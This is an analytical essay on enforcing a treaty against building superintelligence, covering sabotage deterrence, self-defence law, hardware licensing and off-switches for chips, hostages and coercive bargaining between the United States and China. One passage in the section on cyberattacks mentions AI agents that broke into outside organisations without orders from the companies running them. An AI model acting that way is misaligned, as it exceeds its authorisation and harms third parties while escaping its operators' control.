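MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that relying on such threats is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack if its rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing. Detecting it requires inspections, which the state needs the threat to obtain. It could instead threaten to attack something visible, such as factories unrelated to the AI project, but its rival would have good reason to resist this blackmail. A treaty avoids the problem if the parties accept inspections when they sign, before anyone is under suspicion.

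### What would justify an attack?

The development of ASI may include no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn of salami slicing, in which a country approaches ASI in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Defenders of MAIM propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", the point at which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between that point and ASI, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threat even though the generals haven't said how destructive the attack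 would have to be.

The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it looks. No foreign government makes money by partly destroying the American power grid, so it can easily stay well away from the line. But AI companies benefit whenever their systems do more research by themselves, and they will keep going until someone objects. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible, because AI coding agents are now so important to AI engineering. Foreign spies would have to work out when humans had stopped making a real contribution.

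Even a clear recursion might leave too little time to respond. MIRI points out that fully automated research is about the last moment at which anyone could react, and that some researchers expect the remaining steps to go too quickly for anyone to do so. It recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and the draft treaty it published seven months later does this. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may prove necessary, and argue that the inspections MAIM encourages would help enforce them.

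### What would survive a strike?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect sabotage to slow AI progress for a while rather than stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chip designs don't depend on any one site. If bombs destroyed the chips, researchers would still know how to train models. Cyberattacks on a training run may achieve even less, because developers save copies during training and can return to the last good one. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping them.

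The delay from a strike could be short. Suppose the hidden project in western China needs 15 months, and the United States bombs it after six, destroying every chip and every copy of the unfinished model. China takes a year to assemble another 5,000 chips. If training methods are three times as efficient by then, the second run takes five months and finishes 23 months after the first began, a delay of eight months. With a sixfold improvement, the delay is five and a half months.

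A working treaty would lengthen the delay, because the parties would be tracking new chips and restricting research. If training methods did not improve and China needed three years to replace the chips, the same strike would cause a delay of three and a half years.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state whose rivals sabotage it, so the state may as well try. In the terms of the break-even formula, let G be the gain from finishing, K what the attempt costs, and s the chance that sabotage stops it for good. The attempt is worth (1 − s)G − K on average, which is negative only if

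s > 1 − K/G

A project that costs $10 billion and would return $100 billion if it succeeded is worth attempting unless sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. A cautious government might give up at a lower figure. If the chance of sabotage succeeding is too low to deter the project, the other side has to threaten harm beyond the project itself. MIRI expects this to move MAIM from denial towards punishment and greatly increase the risk of escalation.

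Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and might choose a less dangerous method to avoid an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would learn its intentions. This is a reasonable case for having the option of sabotage, but it is more modest than the claim that nobody would dare to build ASI.

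Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981 shows how a programme can survive the loss of its main site. On 7 June Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been hesitant before the attack, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret effort. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites it hid from inspectors, and continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

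The attack may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb, since Iraq had not built one ten years later. Historians disagree because nobody knows what Saddam would have done with the reactor. The worry for AI is that a government that lost a large data centre might also change its methods, turning to small hidden clusters and more efficient algorithms, which are harder to find and to bomb.

### Has anyone struck a nuclear power's weapons programme?

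The target of a strike can also use threats to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders could expect them to make that choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ideas about acceptable force change with circumstances, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think governments will come to see an attempt to dominate the world through ASI as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is of little use for the most important case, sabotage against a nuclear-armed state.

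American officials faced a somewhat harder case in 1963 and 1964, when China was about to test its first bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) that a State Department study in spring 1964 advised against an attack, on the grounds that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, that the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and that China could rebuild.

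In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack without provocation. China exploded its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so bombing the suspected plutonium plant would have missed the bomb's material.

The advisers made one exception. They would look closely at hitting the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason. The equivalent today would be a war over Taiwan. IAPS also thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less extreme during such a war.

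The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is a closer match, because both countries had nuclear weapons, although China had very few. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March, and the fighting spread along the border. The Soviet Union wanted China to negotiate, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Similar hints soon appeared in the press. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) finds that Chinese leaders dismissed the threats at first but took them seriously once they heard that the Soviet Union was sounding out other governments.

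The threat compelled China to agree to talks, which began in October. But the demand was small, and China kept both its weapons and its claim to the island. The danger also continued after China agreed. Its leaders suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put their forces on alert, including their nuclear missiles.

These cases suggest that a government may threaten a nuclear rival to get talks or an inspection, and that the threat may work. They offer less evidence that a threat would make the rival give up something it thinks essential to its survival. An American threat to bomb the building in western China might persuade Beijing to admit inspectors, particularly if Beijing still had time to hide the chips elsewhere. The threat would be less likely to make Beijing give up a project that was a month from ASI.

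Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks futile than threaten them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. It suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing, hiding and hardening their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. Both proposals suit a world without limits on AI. Under a treaty, hidden and scattered data centres would make cheating much easier, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a government was hiding them for protection or to cheat.

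### Cyberattacks and the wrong culprit

A cyberattack looks safer than bombing because it may kill nobody and the victim can keep quiet about it, as Iran largely did after the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. AI has also made cyberattacks cheaper, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). This makes sabotage easier for a state enforcing a treaty, but also for criminals and for any third country that wants to start a conflict.

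Investigators sometimes blame the wrong party even when nobody is trying to frame anyone. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an older youth in Israel who had advised them. In 2018, Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics with software disguised to look North Korean. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make such imitation easier.

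AI agents might also launch an attack that no human ordered. The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 acted without orders from the companies that ran them. If agents from an American laboratory damaged a Chinese data centre during a treaty dispute, Beijing would probably see it as an American attack. It would expect Washington to deny responsibility, so a denial probably wouldn't persuade it. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 might help if Washington could use it to share evidence about the agents quickly.

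Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur might be. That holds for the decision to start a project, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to retaliate, and against whom, after its data centre fails.

### Are the threats more dangerous than an open race?

The alternative to MAIM may be a race to build ASI, rather than the peace assumed in the objections so far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare MAIM with such a race, which they expect to raise the risk of nuclear war because a state that feared permanent domination might attack to prevent it. Deterrence could slow the race and give researchers more time to make AI safe.

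But deterrence could also lead to war. AI systems may find and fix laboratories' weaknesses so well that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and one side might fire at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the most advanced AI. Deterrence also works only if all the important decision-makers believe the threat, and there may always be one who doesn't. And because methods keep improving, the rivals would have to keep making threats for as long as neither trusted the other.

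Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether threats or an unrestrained race would carry the higher risk of nuclear war. That depends on how often threats succeed and what happens when they fail. Suppose an unrestrained race would carry a 10 per cent risk of war, and threats would peacefully prevent the race 60 per cent of the time. Threats would then be safer only if fewer than a quarter of the failures ended in war. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, so they seem right not to choose.

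They are equally unsure about the effect on AI safety. The extra time would help, but governments in a long standoff might train AI systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. Governments might do the same in an open race.

### What a treaty changes

A treaty would settle in advance much of what MAIM leaves governments to guess. Its limits on training and undeclared chips would define which activities could prompt an attack, and inspectors would supply evidence that other governments could examine. An attacker could also say it was enforcing a rule the target had accepted, whereas in 2026 training a large model was an ordinary commercial activity.

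These improvements help most against an open breakout. The attacker would already know which sites held the declared chips, and would have very little time for slower measures. A threat to disable those sites would be more credible than a threat to search a continent for hidden ones.

Hidden compute is a poorer target. The other parties would have to find it first, and after finding one building they could not be sure there wasn't a second. A strike that left a second building running might do more harm than good if it also ended inspections. Force is nearly useless against forbidden research, because that research needs no large site.

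### Is it self-defence?

In their draft, Scher and colleagues base the right to use force partly on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". They reason that ASI anywhere would threaten everyone, and that it could arrive so quickly that states might have to defend themselves pre-emptively.

Using force to stop an AI project would stretch the usual meaning of self-defence. Training a model is not an armed attack, and many lawyers would reject force against a danger that is still developing. Lawyers who think a state may act before it is attacked often cite a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in 1841, which requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A covert project that needs another nine months doesn't meet that test, because there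 is still time for inspections and sanctions. An open breakout that might produce ASI within days comes closer to meeting it.

Israel made a similar argument about Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected it and condemned the attack. Israel's case was weaker because Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the reactor was under international inspection. An attacker under the MIRI draft would have a better case if inspectors had already found a violation.

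Another legal argument is that the parties would have consented to Protective Actions by signing the treaty. But the UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, and it overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft also allows Protective Actions against states that never joined, which would not have consented. The Security Council could make the use of force legal by authorising it, but a permanent member could veto any authorisation against itself.

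A state might attack even if its legal grounds were weak, but weak grounds would affect how other governments responded, including whether they let the attacker use their bases or joined sanctions against it.

### Would a struck state keep its promise not to retaliate?

In paragraph 8 of the draft's Article XII, the parties agree not to treat another party's "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. If every party kept this promise, the United States could bomb the building in western China and no one would retaliate.

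The draft gives the struck state some reasons to hold back. The attacker must publish a statement of the operation's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the operation once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased or the chips have been surrendered or destroyed. China's leaders would therefore have some reason to believe that the bombing was not the start of an invasion.

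But the promise would be hardest to keep after a strike, which is when it matters. A government that was secretly building ASI would already have broken the treaty, and the attacker would be relying on it to obey another clause. An innocent government would have kept its word and been bombed anyway, because the credible evidence that the draft requires can be wrong. Either government could say that the strike was disproportionate and that the promise didn't apply, and a founder's veto could stop the Council from ruling on it.

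If the countries were reversed, and Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Nevada and killed forty engineers, an American president would have to tell the public that the United States had agreed not to respond. Few presidents would do that, whatever the treaty said, and Chinese planners would know this before they fired.

States have sometimes chosen not to retaliate after a strike. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility for more than ten years, Syria claimed that the building was an ordinary military site, and neither side escalated. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Syria's leaders to do nothing. The draft's public statement would make that harder, because a government can't easily ignore an attack that its rival has announced and explained.

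The promise may have more effect on other countries. Governments that had signed it would have a reason not to help China retaliate or join its sanctions against the United States, and a struck state without allied support might settle for a limited response. The promise might also give leaders who didn't want a war an argument against colleagues who did. That argument would be much more persuasive after a cyberattack that ruined some servers than after a missile strike that killed workers.

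## Can penalties be arranged in advance, so that nobody has to attack?

A government that punishes cheating by bombing a data centre or cutting off trade has to decide to act during a crisis, when acting will also hurt its own country. The cheating state can hope that the government won't go through with it. The parties could instead set up the penalty when they sign the treaty, before anyone is under suspicion. A violation would then trigger the penalty automatically, or the accuser would only have to stop doing something, such as renewing a licence.

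### Commitments and hostages

Once the other side has acted, carrying out a threat often just hurts both sides. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) concluded that a threatener gains by visibly giving up its freedom to back out, so that only the other side can still prevent the harm. He advised tying the threat to visible acts and leaving little room for judgement. He also noticed that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening forcible eviction. Chips that lost a tenth of their speed every week would be more like the utility shutoff, whereas bombing the building in western China would be like the eviction.

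Certainty also allows a smaller penalty. If Beijing would gain G by cheating and sees an even chance that Washington would carry out a threat of harm worth 4G, the expected harm is only 2G. An installed mechanism that was 90 per cent certain to work could have the same effect with harm worth about 2.2G, and the smaller penalty would also lower the risk of war. But a mechanism that nobody can stop is dangerous if it punishes the wrong state.

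Rulers once exchanged hostages to back up their promises. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to business, where a firm can put something valuable at risk to show that it will keep its side of a deal. In the simplest model in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009), the party that could cheat first hands over a hostage, which it loses if it cheats. It keeps its word if the hostage is worth more to it than what it would gain by cheating.

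That model assumes that cheating is always detected. If inspectors miss some of it, the hostage has to be as large as the break-even penalty. For the $100 billion project in the earlier example, that penalty is $11 billion if inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats and exposure removes the gain. It rises to $500 billion if they catch 20 per cent and the cheat keeps the gain. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, these hostages would be about 360,000 and 16 million chips. Large hostages also make accidents expensive. If an error had a 2 per cent chance each year of destroying the larger one, its owner would lose an expected $10 billion a year even if it complied.

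A good hostage is valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder. Parisi (2017) explains this with Williamson's example of a besieged king who hands over the uglier of his two daughters, because the enemy is less likely to run off with her. AI chips are a poor hostage because the holder can use them. They would be a better one if they worked only with a key that the giver kept.

Hostages also fail when the holder misjudges how much the giver values them or can't bring himself to harm them. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's young son William as security for a promise. John broke it, and when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. Stephen let William live. A government with its own chip factories, or one that expected a hidden project to succeed within weeks, might care as little about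 losing a data centre it had pledged.

The table compares the main arrangements that could serve as penalties under an AI treaty.

| Arrangement | Does it reach hidden compute? | Could a mistake trigger it? | Does it tempt a state to strike first? | Did the technology exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with expiring licences | Yes, if the hidden chips need licences | Yes, if a renewal doesn't arrive | Yes, if one side can free its own chips | No |
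| Off-switches held by a rival | Rarely, since the signal must reach the chip | Yes, through a false alarm or a hacker | Yes, unless the victim can respond in kind | No |
| Data centres in third countries | No | Unlikely, since somebody has to seize the site | Somewhat, since the owner may use the chips before losing them | Yes |
| Fewer chips | No | No | Little, though both may race to rebuild | Yes |
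| Suspended restraint | It can answer any violation, once found | Yes, through a false accusation | Somewhat, to gain a head start | Yes |
| Shared technology | It can answer any violation, once found | Yes, but sharing can resume | Little | Yes |
| A joint body that controls compute | No | Yes, through a mistaken vote | Somewhat, for the state that hosts the site | Partly |

### Chips that need permission to keep working

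*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip operates only while it has a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews one design in which small circuits inside the chip hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops. To refill it, the chip generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuits check the signature. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, and a cheat would have to defeat them one by one. In another scheme, an unlicensed chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

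The treaty could require several governments to sign each licence. A government that accused another of cheating could then penalize it by not signing. Snapback in the Iran deal worked in a similar way, since sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for large training runs, in which the chips would start only after all the parties had approved the run cryptographically.

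Expiring licences are the only arrangement here that could physically stop hidden chips. If the 5,000 chips in western China had left a declared site in crates marked as scrap, they would stop working when their licences ran out, even if nobody knew where they were. But the licences would not stop older chips that lack the circuits, or chips that China secretly made without them.

A licence also has to expire before a breakout could succeed. If a state seized 100,000 declared chips just after a weekly renewal and ran them at half speed, it could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the chips stopped working. With a three-month licence, it could do nearly 4 × 10^26. If ASI needed 10^26 FLOP, only the weekly licence would prevent the breakout.

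With only two signatories, no voting rule works well. If one government's approval is enough to license chips, a cheating government can license its own. If both must approve, either can shut down the other's AI industry without proving a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests letting a majority extend existing licences when the parties can't agree on new rules, so that no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to agree. This needs at least three signatories, and with exactly three, any two could still threaten the third.

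The same paper identifies a worse danger, which is that a state might secretly find a way to free its own chips and then refuse to sign anyone else's renewals. It would have the only large working stock of AI chips, at least until its rivals freed theirs. A government that merely suspected a rival was close to doing this could decide to act first.

A more ordinary risk is that a lost key or an unrelated dispute could stop chips that hospitals and power companies depend on. The paper proposes a permanent set of basic permissions to keep small clusters and some approved uses running after a licence expires, though it notes that this would probably be very hard to build into the first versions.

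Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, would go further and have chips block forbidden work as it starts. They argue that AI could do so much harm that a penalty afterwards would be pointless. Their design uses a secure processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs, stops computations that break the rules, and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This would prevent violations rather than punish them, so the accuser would not have to make a decision, but somebody would have to write rules that a processor could check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the design would have to be open to inspection and resist tampering by governments, and that early versions may not be secure enough.

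In April 2026, Ansari judged that expiring licences and built-in off-switches still needed research and development. Control of training runs by several parties was more speculative, with no prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work begun at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

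Older chips would remain a problem after that. In an open race where the world's stock doubled every year, chips made before licensing began would make up only a sixteenth of the stock four years later. A treaty that limited chip production would keep their share much higher, so its parties would have to gather the old chips into monitored sites. Scher and colleagues plan to begin that way and give inspectors continuous physical access. They also plan to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that would later allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections.

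### A switch in a rival's hands

A licensed chip stops if it receives no signal, whereas a chip with an off-switch keeps running. Off-switches therefore cause fewer accidental shutdowns, but they are nearly useless against a secret building, because its owner can disconnect it from outside networks.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving each group of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. In the paper's account, states would use this power mostly as leverage, so a country that was behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. The paper compares the result to a less violent version of MAIM. States could stop a data centre in China without sending aircraft over the country, and turning the chips back on would undo most of the damage.

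Such switches keep the peace only if the victim can still respond. Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival's chips are off while its own keep running, and loses 2 if both sides' chips are off. If the victim can always respond, the attacker loses 2, so it has no reason to attack. If shutting down the victim's chips also stops it from responding, the attacker gains 10, and each side has a reason to move first. The switches would therefore have to work independently of the data centres they control, just as a nuclear deterrent has to survive a first strike.

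Because turning off only one side's chips would shift the balance of power, a treaty could link the switches, so that stopping China's training chips stopped an equal number of American ones. The accuser would then suffer too, which would discourage it from using the switches frivolously but might also make it hesitate to respond to a real violation.

Many governments wouldn't accept a kill switch controlled by a rival. Ansari calls the main objection political, because whoever holds the switch has leverage over every country that uses the chips. Proposals to spread that power among several governments exist only in outline. American lawmakers have been wary even of switches under American control. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act doesn't require kill switches and bars any feature that could disable a chip without due process. Hacking is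 another risk, since someone with one stolen key might be able to shut down a country's AI industry.

### Data centres in third countries

Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. These would work as hostages, because each country could seize or destroy the other's. Unlike a switch, this arrangement needs no new technology. An accidental shutdown is also unlikely, because someone would have to send troops or persuade the host government to act.

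The hosted chips would be most useful as hostages if they needed licences from their owner to run. China would then gain little by seizing American chips, because they would stop working. Without this protection, China could be tempted to invent a violation and take them. The owner would also have to encrypt its models, which may be worth more than the chips and are much easier to steal.

A cheating state that expected to finish its hidden project soon could accept losing its hosted chips, and in a crisis it might run them as hard as possible before the other side arrived. The host country would also be vulnerable to pressure, as Mongolia depends heavily on trade with China and could hardly resist a Chinese demand to close an American site. For ordinary violations, a simpler version may be enough, in which a state rents part of its computing from data centres abroad and loses access if it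 cheats.

### Keeping fewer chips

Schelling wrote that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. The equivalent for AI is to destroy chips. If a state kept 10,000 declared H100s instead of 100,000, a breakout that needed 10^26 FLOP would take nearly eight months instead of 23 days. Nobody would have to trigger this delay, and it would give the other parties time to negotiate, impose sanctions or rebuild their own chip stocks.

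If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* treats gathering chips into declared sites as the only feasible choice other than destroying them, because current chips have limited security features. Destroying them would give up many of AI's benefits and make hidden chips matter more. The building in western China would then hold half as many chips as the declared stock of 10,000.

Factories matter as much as chips over the longer term. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* notes that AI chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making them for many. Because a state might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, the article restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips.

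Neither the United States nor China would want to destroy its chips first. Schelling proposed solving a similar problem by dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that each side could test the other's good faith without risking much. The two countries could scrap 1,000 chips each, check the remains and then scrap another 1,000, so that neither would ever be more than one batch behind.

### Ending one's own restraint

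The treaty's parties could also respond to cheating by no longer complying themselves. This needs no new technology, and it can punish forbidden research as well as hidden compute. The threat is credible but flawed, as a short calculation shows.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state earns 3 a year if both sides comply, 4 if it alone cheats, 1 if both race and 0 if it complies while its rival cheats. If Beijing cheats, Washington can raise its own payoff from 0 to 1 by suspending its compliance, so Beijing has good reason to expect a suspension. Suppose each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before. Cheating brings an extra 1 a year until the other side finds out, and a suspension then takes away 2 a year. The table shows the shortest suspension, in whole years, that would deter cheating. It also shows the risk of catastrophe if each year of racing carried a 10 per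 cent chance of one, a risk the payoff of 1 already includes.

| Time before discovery | Value of cheating until then | Suspension needed | Chance of catastrophe during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1 year | 10% |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 2 years | 19% |
| 5 years | 4.1 | 5 years | 41% |

Restoring the balance is enough to deter cheating here, because racing leaves the cheat worse off than the treaty did, though Iklé thought that merely restoring the balance would deter nobody. But slow detection requires a long suspension, which brings back the danger that the treaty was meant to remove. A long suspension is also less credible, because once the cheat agreed to stop, both sides would get 3 a year by restoring the treaty at once and only 1 by continuing to race. The cheat could therefore expect early forgiveness.

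The calculation also assumes that there will be a next year. If the race produced ASI during the suspension, the winner might never have to negotiate again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this case. It gives compliance a value of 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. If q is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win, defecting is worth

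1.5 × 0.9 × q = 1.35q

That is less than 1 as long as q is below 74 per cent. An evenly matched race would put q at 50 per cent, so the treaty could survive a moderate head start. If winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to 56 per cent, and almost any head start would be too much for the treaty to survive. Detection speed matters greatly because every month before discovery raises q.

Locks installed on chips can weaken this penalty. If chips enforced the treaty's limits and China secretly broke the locks on its chips, the United States would need time to unlock its own before it could race. An agreement that relied on inspection alone would let it respond immediately. According to the paper, this would probably make the inspection-based agreement more stable, but that agreement could also collapse into a sudden and very dangerous race, because both sides would still have large stocks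 of unrestricted chips.

A false accusation could cause the same collapse. If Washington stopped observing the treaty's limits because it wrongly believed Beijing had cheated, Beijing would see the United States breaking the treaty and do the same. To limit the damage, the parties could agree to suspend one rule at a time, perhaps by tripling the permitted size of training runs while keeping the inspectors in place.

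### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A state that cheats can also lose a benefit that the treaty gave it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous ones. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

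Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work the same way. If the leader paid it all at once, the laggard could spend the money on racing. If the leader paid a little every year, it would eventually get so far ahead that it no longer needed to pay, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The arrangement therefore penalises cheating by either side, and in the model it can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

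Arranging penalties in advance doesn't work for every pair of rivals. Stafford and Trager find that when being first brings large rewards, a deal is possible only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is nearly level may prefer to keep racing, while one that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get a deal. China's position in 2026 may have been within the workable range, but the model provides no way to measure the gap in practice.

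The United States could share medical AI, for example, or access to a monitored model. If it could withdraw that access, it could penalize Chinese cheating, but China would have to trust it not to withdraw access for other reasons. Giving China a copy to keep would remove that worry, but also the penalty. Sharing in regular instalments would be a compromise, since China would keep what it had already received and could lose only future instalments.

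### A joint body that controls the chips

The most ambitious arrangement would take advanced AI out of national control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version in which a shared international project does all frontier development. Members would use the project's computing and models, and a member caught cheating would lose access. The project could do this within minutes because it would already run the machines, and the cheater would be left with only its hidden chips.

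A country could still seize the data centres on its soil. American officials faced the same problem with atomic energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous plants and spread them among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and similar plants on their own soil. The equivalent for AI would be to give each major power a comparable share of the joint body's chips, so that a seizure would start a race on roughly equal terms.

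Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, objecting to the loss of its veto and to the United States keeping its bombs until the new system was working. An AI body would face the same two objections. If the United States and China kept their vetoes, neither could count on the body to punish the other, but if they gave them up, each would have to let other governments cut off its most advanced AI. The country that was ahead would also want to keep its lead until the controls were shown to work, while the other would want it to give up that lead first.

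## How can an accused state be given a way to back down?

Suppose Washington tells Beijing to surrender the 5,000 chips in western China by 1 April or face sanctions and perhaps sabotage. On its own, this deadline is an on-ramp, a step that commits both sides to go further unless one of them gives way. It becomes an off-ramp if Washington also says what would end the dispute. For example, Washington might promise that once inspectors had counted the chips out of the building, it would lift its sanctions within 48 hours and make no further demands. Washington would look weak if it let the deadline pass without acting, whether or not it had offered such terms, but Beijing has a good reason to comply in time only if the terms are on offer.

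An on-ramp in a crisis leads away from cooperation, but the term can also mean a route into an agreement. The stages in which MIRI imagines the United States and China moving from a hotline to binding limits are an on-ramp in this second sense.

### Why a threat needs a promise

In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on about 230,000 computers, and the attackers demanded $300 to $600 to release them. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly (2025) explains in *The Art of Coercion* that many doubted paying would get their files back.

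A state accused of hiding chips has to make a similar judgement. Suppose it values the project at V, and a penalty would do it harm C. It sees a chance t that the accuser will punish it if it refuses to stop, and a chance r that the accuser will punish it even if it does stop. Stopping is the better choice only if

(t − r)C > V

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm to the accused state, and its project is worth 45 units to it. If the state expects a 70 per cent chance of attack if it continues and a 20 per cent chance if it stops, stopping reduces its expected harm by 50 units, so it stops. Now suppose the accuser moves bombers closer to make its threat more convincing, which raises the chance of attack if the state continues to 90 per cent. If the accused takes the bombers as a sign that an attack is coming anyway, the chance it expects if it stops might rise to 50 per cent. Stopping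 would then reduce its expected harm by only 40 units, so it would continue. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes an experiment in which 1,028 Americans advised their government in an imaginary crisis. China was demanding recognition of its claim to islands that Japan controls. Respondents who read that China had the stronger forces in the region found its threat more believable but had less faith that it would stop at the islands. On balance, they were more willing to concede. Some respondents also read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the deal were about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and its threat seemed no weaker to them. Leaders in a real crisis may react differently from members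 of the public reading a story, but the result suggests that a government can make its assurances more believable without weakening its threats.

Accused states often have good reason to expect punishment whatever they do. Pauly found that South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear programme in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. By his account, Roosevelt answered Japanese concessions in the autumn of 1941 with further demands, and Japan's leaders concluded that the oil embargo would never end. China would have the same worry, since Washington also objects to its trade practices and cyberespionage. Treaty sanctions would therefore have to be separate from all other sanctions and end once the accused state closed the suspect facility, even if other disputes continued.

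The official who promises to lift sanctions may also lack the power to do so. A 2017 American law limited the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia without Congress. A president would need the authority to lift sanctions on China before offering Beijing relief. The offer would be more convincing if the sanctions expired after 90 days unless renewed, because Congress would not have to act to end them.

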